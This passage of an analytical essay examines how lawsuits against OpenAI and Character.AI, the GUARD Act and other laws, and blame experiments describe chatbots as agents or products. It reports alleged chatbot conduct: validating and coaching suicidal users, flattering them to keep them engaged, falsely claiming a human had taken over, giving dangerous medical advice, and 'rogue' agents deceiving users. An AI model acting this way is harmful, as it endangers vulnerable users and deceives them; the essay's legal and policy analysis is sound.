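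The legal claims are about the company. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents' claims included strict product liability and negligence, each over the product's design and its lack of warnings. They alleged that OpenAI knew GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, would endanger vulnerable users without safeguards because it remembered earlier conversations, imitated empathy and flattered the user. According to *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (Godoy, 2025), the parents wanted the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse questions about methods of self-harm and warn of psychological dependency.

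A coach has aims, unlike a defective product, but the parents combined the two pictures when they said ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed: to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed" (quoted by Courthouse News). In this account, the chatbot encouraged Adam because OpenAI designed it to. They describe the chatbot as an agent when telling what happened, but treating it as a product gives them a company to sue. They also called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

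The complaint's wording doesn't show that the parents or their lawyers believe ChatGPT has a will. People say that a drug killed a patient or that a slot machine took someone's savings without believing that either has a will. Every legal claim in the complaint would stay the same if "coached" were replaced with "produced instructions and reassurance". Lawyers also write complaints partly for reporters and future jurors, who may find a story about a villain easier to follow than an explanation of a training method.

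But the humanlike verbs may also help the legal argument for treating ChatGPT as a product. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT "wasn’t just providing information" but "cultivating a relationship with Adam". If ChatGPT only provided information, OpenAI could compare itself to a library or a search engine, and courts have been reluctant to hold anyone liable for information. A relationship that grows over months because ChatGPT stores details about the user and gives flattering replies sounds more like a result of how the product was designed.

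Garcia's side combined the pictures too. On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, Tech Justice Law describes Sewell as "sexually groomed" by characters and the wider danger as "manipulative chatbot design". In its analysis of the ruling, the group had described the same characters' output as just strings of probable words. These descriptions are less inconsistent than they look, because a company can intend a program to seem loving without intending any particular sentence. Still, a defence lawyer could use the description of the output as strings of words to challenge the grooming claim before a jury.

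### Later suits over suicide and violence

Describing a chatbot with humanlike verbs matters more when the verbs come from a statute. Zane Shamblin, 23, died by suicide in 2025 after a conversation of more than four hours with ChatGPT. His parents alleged that OpenAI had "aided, advised or encouraged" his suicide, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, and breaking a criminal law can help prove negligence. Four of the 12 suits that a San Francisco court combined in early 2026 rely on this crime, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

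A crime of intent requires a mind, and the law doesn't recognise ChatGPT as having one. The Shamblins therefore alleged that OpenAI itself encouraged suicide, by designing a product that kept talking to suicidal users instead of refusing. This may be harder to prove than a defective design, because OpenAI's staff might have wanted people to keep chatting and been careless about the danger without intending to encourage a suicide.

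The Shamblins also alleged that ChatGPT displayed a message that it was handing the conversation over to a human, although no human took over. Few users otherwise believe that a person is typing, so the product itself would have created that belief. This complaint makes sense under any of the four folk theories because it concerns a false statement about the service.

Other suits concern violence. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and separate suits over the two deaths allege that ChatGPT contributed to them. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit over Soelberg's death while a state court handled the one over his mother's, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His order did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

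That month, an unnamed woman brought another kind of claim against the company, negligent entrustment, in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). People usually bring this claim against someone who lends a car to a driver known to be dangerous. Under it, the chatbot is purely a tool, and the danger comes from the person who received it. She also claimed defective design, which means that at least part of the danger comes from the chatbot, and a jury could accept both.

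A suit from October 2026 resembles the case of the imaginary 15-year-old. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. They accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a licence, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They are comparing ChatGPT to a human doctor, but people can make that comparison without believing that ChatGPT is anything like one.

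*AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (MacCarthy, 2025) turns that comparison into a general rule. MacCarthy denies that chatbots have consciousness or independent agency. He proposes that a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable, and should have whatever free-speech defence a human would have. Courts would then treat the chatbot as the company's agent in the legal sense, like an employee, which is nearly the opposite of what Air Canada argued in *Moffatt*.

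MacCarthy doubts that disclaimers should protect companies. He imagines a carmaker that announces that its brakes sometimes fail and asks drivers not to rely on them. Under his approach, courts would give much less weight to the warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

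Uthmeier has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* had noted that Character.AI is not "a 'person'" with rights under the Bill of Rights, and a chatbot can't be a criminal defendant either. Prosecutors would have to show what OpenAI or its employees knew and did, even if a transcript read like a conversation between conspirators. A criminal case makes it especially tempting to compare a chatbot with a person, because a human who gave a killer the same answers might be an accomplice.

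Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states used the same outside lawyers and that their complaints shared many identical passages. The similar wording is therefore poor evidence that the eight attorneys general independently formed the same view of chatbots.

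The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite violence, suicide, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also object to the collection of children's data. This approach largely avoids the question of what a chatbot is. If a company promises parents that a product is safe for teenagers, a court can compare the promise with the company's own records without deciding whether the product's output is speech.

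Both theories of how chatbots work still appear in the suits. The states treat flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI, not the chatbot, was manipulating users to keep them engaged. They also raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against the user's wishes, which sounds more like the agent theory. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of such agents.

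A press release from Tech Justice Law (2026) about new private suits filed the same day opens with a parent's statement that OpenAI "is allowed to talk to children", with no mention of the chatbot. The Air Canada tribunal took the same view of a company and its chatbot, and the parent's version requires no theory of how either works.

None of the states' cases had produced a ruling by late October, but they may affect legislation sooner than they affect OpenAI. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects that, whether or not Florida wins, other plaintiffs will use its complaint as a model and lawmakers will learn from it which features they might prohibit.

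### The companies' other defences

Besides free speech, companies point to the user's own acts and circumstances. OpenAI replied to the Raines in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. It said his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The argument is serious because many people at risk talk to chatbots, and some would have died anyway. But earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, since a product can make an existing danger worse. The referrals may even help the Raines, because they suggest that the software repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversation continued.

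Another defence is that the company didn't know what a user intended. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The argument is stronger here than in the suicide cases if each of the gunman's questions looked harmless on its own, because millions of people ask about weapons or busy places for ordinary reasons.

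Whether OpenAI "knew" depends partly on which picture of the chatbot a court adopts. The law usually treats an employer as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If ChatGPT counts as an employee, as MacCarthy's rule suggests, telling it something might count as telling OpenAI. If it is only a text predictor, nobody at OpenAI learned anything from the conversation. Neither picture fits a company that scans conversations for danger. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults name a trusted contact, whom it may alert if automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm. This doesn't show what OpenAI could have detected a year earlier.

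Companies can also argue that a feature that harmed one user helps many others. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and a warm reply may comfort someone who has no one else to talk to. If ChatGPT refused every question about methods of self-harm, as the Raines want, it would also refuse some nurses and novelists. Design-defect law allows these benefits to be weighed against the risks. The result may depend on the remedy, since an age check would inconvenience an adult user much less than removing the chatbot's memory would.

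### No jury verdict

As of early December 2026, no jury is known to have decided a case about harm from a chatbot. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. In July, a judge was still working out how to organise the combined cases in San Francisco. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

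Jury instructions would show how a judge understood the chatbot. The judge would have to tell jurors whether to consider only the app's features or also what the chatbot wrote, and how to decide what the company knew. Because *Garcia* settled, Conway never had to instruct a jury on these questions.

In the closest real verdict, a social media case, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports. No one in that case suggested that a video feed had a mind. If a chatbot tells a boy it loves him, jurors might be angrier at the company, or they might put some of the blame on the chatbot. Only experiments with mock jurors have tested this so far.

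## Age limits and how lawmakers describe chatbots, 2025 to 2026

On 16 September 2025, while their lawsuits moved slowly, three parents testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. They were Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother who called herself Jane Doe. The other witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Hawley had also invited the companies, but none came.

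Speakers at a hearing often describe a chatbot and propose a remedy within a few minutes. If their descriptions determined their remedies, speakers who described chatbots differently would likely have asked for different laws.

### The hearing of September 2025

The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), contains at least five pictures of a chatbot.

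| Picture | Words used | What the same speaker asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | Hawley: chatbots "quite deliberately groomed" boys | Let families sue the companies before a jury |
| Defective product | Senator Richard Blumenthal: "like a toaster or an automobile" | A legal duty of care for companies |
| Programmers' work | Doe: "the people programming it" | Safety tests and certification before release, and the right to sue |
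| Store of internet text | Prinstein: it can "pull" harmful material from across the internet | Reminders that AI is not human, privacy rules, clear liability |
| Mirror | Torney: "They put out what you put in" | Age checks and no companion chatbots for minors |

The speakers were less consistent than the table suggests. Torney also said that chatbots were "programmed to maintain engagement" and had learned from suicide forums and the rest of the internet. Unlike a mirror, a program built to hold a user's attention has a goal, but he asked for the same age checks throughout. Hawley called one chatbot an "entity" that was trying to undermine a mother's authority, and a little later called it "this algorithm, this thing".

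Doe came closest to the script theory. Her teenage son, who is autistic, had used Character.AI and was living in a treatment centre. She said "The chatbot", corrected herself with "or really in my mind, the people programming it", and then said "they" had encouraged him to hurt himself. An employee probably did not write those messages. A language model composed them, though another user may have written the character's description, since users can create characters on the app. But Doe may not have meant that anybody wrote the sentences. Her remedies depend only on whether the company could have found the danger by testing.

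Raine told the senators that ChatGPT refuses to discuss some politically sensitive topics, and concluded that OpenAI could have made it refuse to discuss self-harm with his son. His argument relies on how ChatGPT behaves, not on a theory of how it works. It is broadly right, because developers can train a model to refuse, but they can't guarantee that it always will. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

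The speakers who made chatbots sound most like people did not shift blame from the company to the machine. Raine said that ChatGPT had "groomed" his son, and asked OpenAI to guarantee that the model was safe or withdraw it. Hawley attributed the companies' conduct to "profit". Doe compared the chatbot to a person to show how serious the harm was, not to explain what had caused it. A psychologist had played down her son's experience because "this is a chatbot", and she asked whether it would matter more if a person had done the same.

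Senator Marsha Blackburn used a comparison that fits none of the four folk theories. She listed things that the law already keeps from children, including alcohol, tobacco, strip clubs and certain films, and complained that the online world had no such limits. Her comparison supports an age limit without relying on any theory of how chatbots work.

Several of the remedies also predated the senators' concern about chatbots. Blackburn and Blumenthal had spent three years on the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill that would impose a duty of care, and Blumenthal suggested adding chatbots to it. Senator Richard Durbin, a former trial lawyer who had fought tobacco companies for decades, wanted to give victims "a day in court". The senators' views of language models can hardly have caused preferences they already had, although they may have led the senators to think that the old remedies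 suited chatbots.

### From the hearing to the GUARD Act

Hawley described chatbots differently on different occasions. Two days after the hearing, he demanded documents from five companies and told them "your company's products are responsible", according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). On 28 October, he introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, with Blumenthal and 18 other senators from both parties. In the announcement, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), he warned of "fake empathy". Blumenthal, who had earlier compared AI to a toaster, now spoke of "treacherous chatbots".

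Both men supported the same ban. If chatbots have no feelings, "fake empathy" is more accurate than "groomed", while "treacherous" suggests an enemy with plans.

The sponsors also overstated what a statistic showed. Torney had told the hearing that three in four teenagers had used AI companions. In the October announcement, Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship", but teenagers who have tried a companion chatbot haven't necessarily replaced a friend with it.

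The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version of the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. Both the original and amended versions would prohibit companies from giving minors access to AI companions, but the committee changed much of the rest. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) contains both texts.

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Gives humanlike responses and "is designed to" encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction, through affectionate or emotional exchanges or a persistent character |
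| Whose age companies must check | Every chatbot user's | Every AI companion user's |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Crime concerning self-harm and violence | Offering a chatbot that encourages them, whatever the user's age | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

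Under the amended bill, a company could check ages using an identity document, or using age information based on such a document and supplied by a bank, an app store or the maker of a phone's operating system. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable method" that can identify adults. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough. Companies would have to freeze existing AI companion accounts on the day the law took effect, restore only those of verified adults, and repeat the check periodically.

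The notices would apply to all chatbots covered by the bill, which, unlike California's 2018 bot law, doesn't require intent to deceive. Chatbots would also have to tell users that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The 15-year-old whose medicine makes her tired would therefore read a warning to consult a professional, but the chatbot could still answer her question. If its advice harmed her, the company might cite that warning in its defence, as OpenAI did with its own warnings in *Walters*.

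The criminal provisions combine the agent and product theories. The chatbot is the grammatical subject of "solicits, induces, or coerces", as a human criminal would be. But the offence is making such a chatbot publicly available while knowing or recklessly disregarding what it does. Prosecutors would have to prove a company's state of mind, but not that the chatbot intended anything. The Shamblins had no such provision to rely on when they accused OpenAI of encouraging suicide.

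The committee formally reported the bill on 11 May 2026, which put it on the Senate's calendar. The bill does not appear to have received a floor vote by early December. House members introduced a companion bill on 30 April, according to Representative Foushee's office (2026). The office's announcement includes a supporter's warning about "predatory AI chatbots".

### Whether mechanism, purpose or effect defines a companion

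The bill's definition of a chatbot includes a little about how chatbots work. The program must accept open-ended input and produce responses that are "not fully predetermined". If programmers had written every answer in advance, as the script theory holds, the ban would not apply to ChatGPT.

The bill isn't limited to language models, and read literally, it might keep minors from using ELIZA, a program from 1966. ELIZA's replies were arguably not fully predetermined, since they reused the user's own words. The bill exempts programs that give only "contextualized replies" and can't respond outside a narrow purpose, but ELIZA's therapist script would reply to almost anything and invited people to talk about their feelings.

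As introduced, the bill defined a companion by what its designers intended. A company could have answered that it designed a general assistant, which some users chose to treat as a friend. OpenAI might have said this about ChatGPT, which the Raines thought was a study tool. That answer is less useful under the amended definition, because a chatbot can now qualify through "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment". At the hearing, Raine quoted ChatGPT telling Adam that it was "still your friend". A transcript with many such replies would be evidence under the new wording, whatever OpenAI intended.

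A chatbot can also qualify by keeping a persistent character and presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. This part of the bill uses the agent theory without endorsing it. A company can't avoid coverage by proving that its program has no feelings, because the definition depends on how the program presents itself.

The bill does not require the chatbot to have any effect on the user, so the ban would cover a teenager who knows exactly how language models work as well as one who thinks the chatbot loves him. But a chatbot may become a companion partly because of what the user writes, since one way to meet the definition is to engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The chatbot would probably not be a companion if the 15-year-old asked only about side effects, but it might be if she added that she was frightened and it comforted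 her over several messages.

Medill News Service, a student news agency, reported that the bill distinguished companions from chatbots like ChatGPT. The sponsors may have intended that, but the text names no products, and the same chatbot could answer factual questions for one user and act as a friend to another. A company has to check ages before it knows which kind of conversation will follow. It could check every user's age, train its chatbot to be less affectionate, or exclude minors to be safe.

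These consequences give companies an interest in how legislators define a companion. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A definition based on purpose is likely to suit a company selling a general assistant better than one based on behaviour, and the company can prefer it without holding any particular theory of how the assistant works.

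### Speech, privacy and lost benefits

Civil liberties groups and some think tanks objected to the bill, mostly without disputing that chatbots had harmed children.

In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that the ban would restrict a great deal of speech and was not "content-neutral." American courts rarely uphold laws that restrict speech because of what it expresses. At the hearing, Prinstein had tried to avoid this problem by blaming functions such as notifications, and programming that tricks children into thinking a chatbot is human. "It's not the content," he said. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia* between an app's features and its expression. The committee's new definition makes that distinction harder to maintain, because affection appears in the content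 of the replies.

Blumenthal predicted that the companies would talk about "the First Amendment, free enterprise, and 'trust us.'" At the hearing he had said that a chatbot was a service sold for profit and that the First Amendment did not protect it. That argument is weak on its own, since newspapers and films are also sold for profit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a better one, telling Medill that chatbots have a "diluted" interest in free speech compared with social media. He didn't explain why, but a social media post usually has a human author who wants to be heard, and a chatbot's reply may not. The bill prepares for a court challenge by declaring that protecting children from such companions is a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use when they decide whether a restriction on speech can stand.

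Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but said that its age checks carried potential privacy and security risks and that the committee could "fine tune" them. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told Medill that age checks become identity checks, which might deter people from asking anonymously about politics or a sensitive medical problem. She described checks on all chatbot users, as in the original bill, but the committee had limited them to users of companions. The bill also requires companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it when sending it and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but adults would still have to prove their age to use a companion.

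The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that users would have to verify their age every time they talked to an AI companion, but the amended bill requires only periodic checks. Misunderstanding a bill can affect people's policy preferences as much as misunderstanding chatbots does.

Other critics feared that children would lose access to useful AI tools. EFF, a digital rights group, gave the example of a homework helper that says "good question". It might have counted as a companion under the earlier definition, which covered any humanlike chatbot designed to encourage emotional interaction. The new definition is less likely to cover the helper, though it could if a pupil told the helper how upset she was about an exam. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted for the bill and then asked for changes, citing a school in his state that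 he said had got "extraordinary results using AI with kids".

Hawley answered that the bill doesn't ban children from chatbots. ITIF replied that companions can themselves be useful to minors as tutors, coaches or a way to practise social skills, and that most young people use them as tools and "don’t confuse them with a friend". ITIF's article gives no evidence for this last claim about what young people believe. Even if it is true, a small share of a very large number of users could still be in danger.

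ITIF also wanted parents, not Congress, to decide, and pointed out that the bill has no exception for parental consent. Mullin (2026) made a similar complaint about another federal bill in EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Hawley had prepared his answer to this objection at the hearing, when he asked Doe about her precautions. She had set screen-time limits, used parental controls and kept her son off social media, but he had still got into trouble. Her experience shows that careful parenting may not be enough, though one family's case can't show how often parental controls fail.

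### California, product liability and Australia

States proposed their own chatbot rules without waiting for Congress. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August and warned of a patchwork of rules. New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors in June, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

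On 13 October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had faced a choice between safeguards and something close to a ban. He signed Senate Bill 243, which defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Customer-service bots and some video game characters are exempt.

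Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Developers would have found this hard to promise, because nobody can test every prompt in advance. Newsom wrote that he shared the bill's aim but feared it could unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors, who he said needed to learn to use AI safely.

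Newsom's two decisions are hard to explain by his theory of how chatbots work, since he presumably held the same theory when he made both. Someone else with that theory could have signed both bills or neither. Newsom accepted that companion chatbots could be dangerous and weighed the danger against what children would lose.

The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin described at the hearing and introduced with Hawley later that month, addresses companies' responsibility for harm, not users' ages. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective design or missing warnings. Conway had accepted the product label only for some claims in *Garcia*. By passing the bill, Congress could settle whether the law treats chatbots as products without deciding what they really are. A jury would still have to decide whether a particular design was defective, and the company could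 invoke the First Amendment.

Durbin's case for the bill was about incentives. He told the parents, "If you put a price on this conduct, it'll change." That argument would apply equally to a scripted chatbot and a language model, provided the company could do something to prevent the harm.

Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI, also asked for new legislation. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* summarises his proposal as heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity". That wording makes the chatbot sound like an accomplice, although the penalties would fall on the company.

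Australia's age rule is narrower than the one in the amended GUARD Act. Under industry codes that its online safety regulator registered in September 2025 and that took effect in March 2026, providers of companion chatbots must keep minors away from sexual material and from content that encourages self-harm or disordered eating, using age checks where necessary. A 15-year-old in Australia may still use a companion chatbot that avoids those subjects. The American bill would forbid this, however harmless the conversation. The Australian rule reflects a concern about what children see, while the American bill reflects a concern about children becoming attached to chatbots. Both concerns are compatible with a correct understanding of language models.

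### Accusations of programmed bias

Politicians come closest to the script theory when they accuse a company of giving its chatbot political opinions. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal documents.

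That month Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can show compliance by disclosing material such as the system prompt instead of the model's weights.

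Suspicion of deliberate steering is not foolish. Companies can steer answers through system prompts and training, as DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen show. Two other cases are well documented:

- In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew people of various races in historical settings where they made no sense, including as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the program to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases in which it shouldn't.
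- In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

In both cases, an instruction or a training goal could explain the pattern of odd behaviour, and the company confirmed the cause. The Gemini case also shows that a company can deliberately steer its chatbot and get a result it did not want.

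A ranking of presidents is much weaker evidence. The question forces the chatbot to put somebody last. It may give a different order if asked again, and a search may have supplied recent articles that criticise the president in office. The training text may also contain more criticism of one president than of another, and the raters whose preferences shaped the model may have liked certain political answers without any instruction from the company. The last two causes could produce a lasting bias that is not deliberate, though a voter might still reasonably want the company to correct it.

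An investigator could distinguish between some of these explanations by asking the question many times, changing the wording, turning off web search and comparing the results with and without the company's system prompt. The instructions given to raters would also help, so in that respect Bailey's demand for documents was more sensible than his reliance on the rankings that prompted it.

The federal order's neutrality rule covers judgements that developers build in intentionally, so it may miss bias from training text. A company that tries to remove that bias has to steer its model more. Someone also has to define neutrality, and raters or engineers would have to apply that definition when they train the model. The order therefore can't eliminate people's influence over political answers, although disclosure could make some of it visible.

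In these disputes, the complaint probably came before any belief about programming. Politicians object when chatbots disfavour their own side, and the theory that someone at the company arranged this makes the objection more serious. Raine had cited the same company power over political answers to argue for safety.

### What lawmakers know and respond to

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Many felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, yet a majority supported government oversight. Democrats supported it more consistently, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. The public had likewise wanted rules in 2017 despite knowing little about AI. The survey covered AI in general, including surveillance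 and unemployment, so it reveals little about how officials thought chatbots worked. It also did not cover the members of Congress who would vote on the GUARD Act.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), by Schiff and Schiff, describes a field experiment on what gets legislators' attention. An AI policy organisation working with the researchers emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators. Each legislator received, at random, a story about AI's effects, expert information or a plain message about the organisation. The researchers measured engagement, such as clicks on links to further material. The stories and the expert information drew about the same engagement, and both drew more than the plain message.

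Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the hearing transcript. But it measured clicks rather than votes, and a legislator who opens a link may still oppose the law it recommends. The experiment also compared kinds of message, not theories of how AI works. Nobody tested whether an accurate explanation of token prediction would have done better or worse than a false one.

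Durbin said that Judiciary Committee senators of very different views had voted unanimously for earlier child safety bills because families came and told them what had happened, and "what was an issue far away came close to home". Doe's, Garcia's and Raine's testimony was probably more powerful than an email. But the parents wanted somewhat different things. When Senator Katie Britt asked each witness for the one change that would help most, Garcia wanted to keep under-18s off chatbots altogether. Raine called parental controls the bare minimum and added that he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old as it had talked to his son, a concern the ban for minors would not address.

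Stories about chatbots easily turn them into characters, which some advocates want to avoid. Public Citizen objected to humanlike design in its report *Chatbots Are Not People*, published before most of these cases. Prinstein told the senators that children were replacing human relationships with relationships with companies' "data mining tools", and wanted chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not human. Hawley said at the start of the hearing that AI was not a friend, a therapist, a pastor or a priest, but then described chatbots grooming boys.

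Different wording might make it clearer who is responsible, but "the chatbot groomed him" is shorter than "the company released a program that produced sexual messages to a child", and listeners understand it immediately. Judging by the 22–0 vote, senators can support the same bill whether they talk about predators or toasters.

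## Whom people blame: experiments and mock juries, 2021 to 2026

Senator Hawley said that chatbots had groomed boys, but he still wanted families to sue the companies. Jurors who hear that a chatbot "tried" or "decided" to do something might blame the chatbot, and so blame the company that built it less. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested this idea, mostly by giving people a short story about some harm and asking who was responsible.

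### The case of "Dr. A.I."

One of these stories resembles that of the 15-year-old and her medicine. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice were hospitalized, and one died. The students then rated, on a 100-point scale, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

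The story came in two versions. In one, Dr. A.I. was the grammatical agent. It "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew", and it "made an error". In the other, it was an instrument that "was designed to provide" advice based on "the company's data", and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. Earlier research gave some reason to expect the wording to affect blame. In an experiment that Petersen and Almor cite, people who read that a Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" assigned her more blame and more financial liability for the fire than people who read that "the candle toppled".

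| Average responsibility | AI as agent (57 students) | AI as instrument (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Both groups held the company most responsible, and the wording barely changed the averages. If anything, participants held the company slightly more responsible when Dr. A.I. was the agent. Yet the paper concludes that agent wording made all participants hold the company less responsible.

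Petersen and Almor consider the averages uninformative because the ratings bunched together. For the AI, the most common answers were 0, 50 and 100, so an average of 49 is a poor guide to a typical student's answer. They instead used ordinal regression, which uses the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. That is a reasonable choice for such data, but it doesn't explain why the result points in the opposite direction from the averages.

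The explanation probably lies in the paper's model, which let the effect of the wording depend on the students' self-rated experience with AI. In a model like this, the figure reported as the effect of wording is the effect at one level of experience, often the lowest, rather than an average over all the students. A second figure gives the change in that effect as experience rises. For blame of the company, the two figures have opposite signs (z = −2.01 and z = 2.42), so the effect gets weaker as experience rises and may eventually reverse. The paper instead describes an effect that goes in one direction for everybody and is strongest among the experienced.

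Agent wording may have slightly raised blame of the company among students with little experience, who made up most of the sample, and lowered it among the rest. This reading fits all the published numbers, but it is inferred only from their signs. The data are public, so anyone can check it.

Experience was more clearly related to how much the students blamed the AI. The least experienced quarter gave it an average blame rating of 60, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. Agent wording raised the AI's rating only among the less experienced students. Petersen and Almor infer that experience makes people less likely to treat an AI as a person. The interviews by Rapp and colleagues are consistent with this, since regular users in that study took strange replies for errors. But the students rated their own experience, and the median rating was 10 out of 100. Most were in their first or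 second year of university, so even the more experienced ones may not have known how a language model works.

The sample was also small. Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students and dropped 35 who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story. They didn't set the sample size in advance, and stopped recruiting when the effect size seemed to have stabilized. The two versions of the story also differed in more than grammar. Only the first called the advice an error, and only the second mentioned the company's data, which could have drawn attention to the company. Both ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have suggested to all the students that it was to blame.

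### Giving the machine a mind

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used a more explicit cue than grammar to suggest that an AI has a mind. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status staff first in line for Covid vaccines or had kept important news from the public. Some read that the AI was called "Tay" and was a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Others read about the same AI without a name or hobbies.

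Participants rated Tay's fault at 3.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for the nameless program. They also rated the company's fault higher with Tay, at 6.04 compared with 5.63 with the nameless program. That difference could easily be chance, but if the machine took blame away from its maker, the company's rating should have been lower with Tay.

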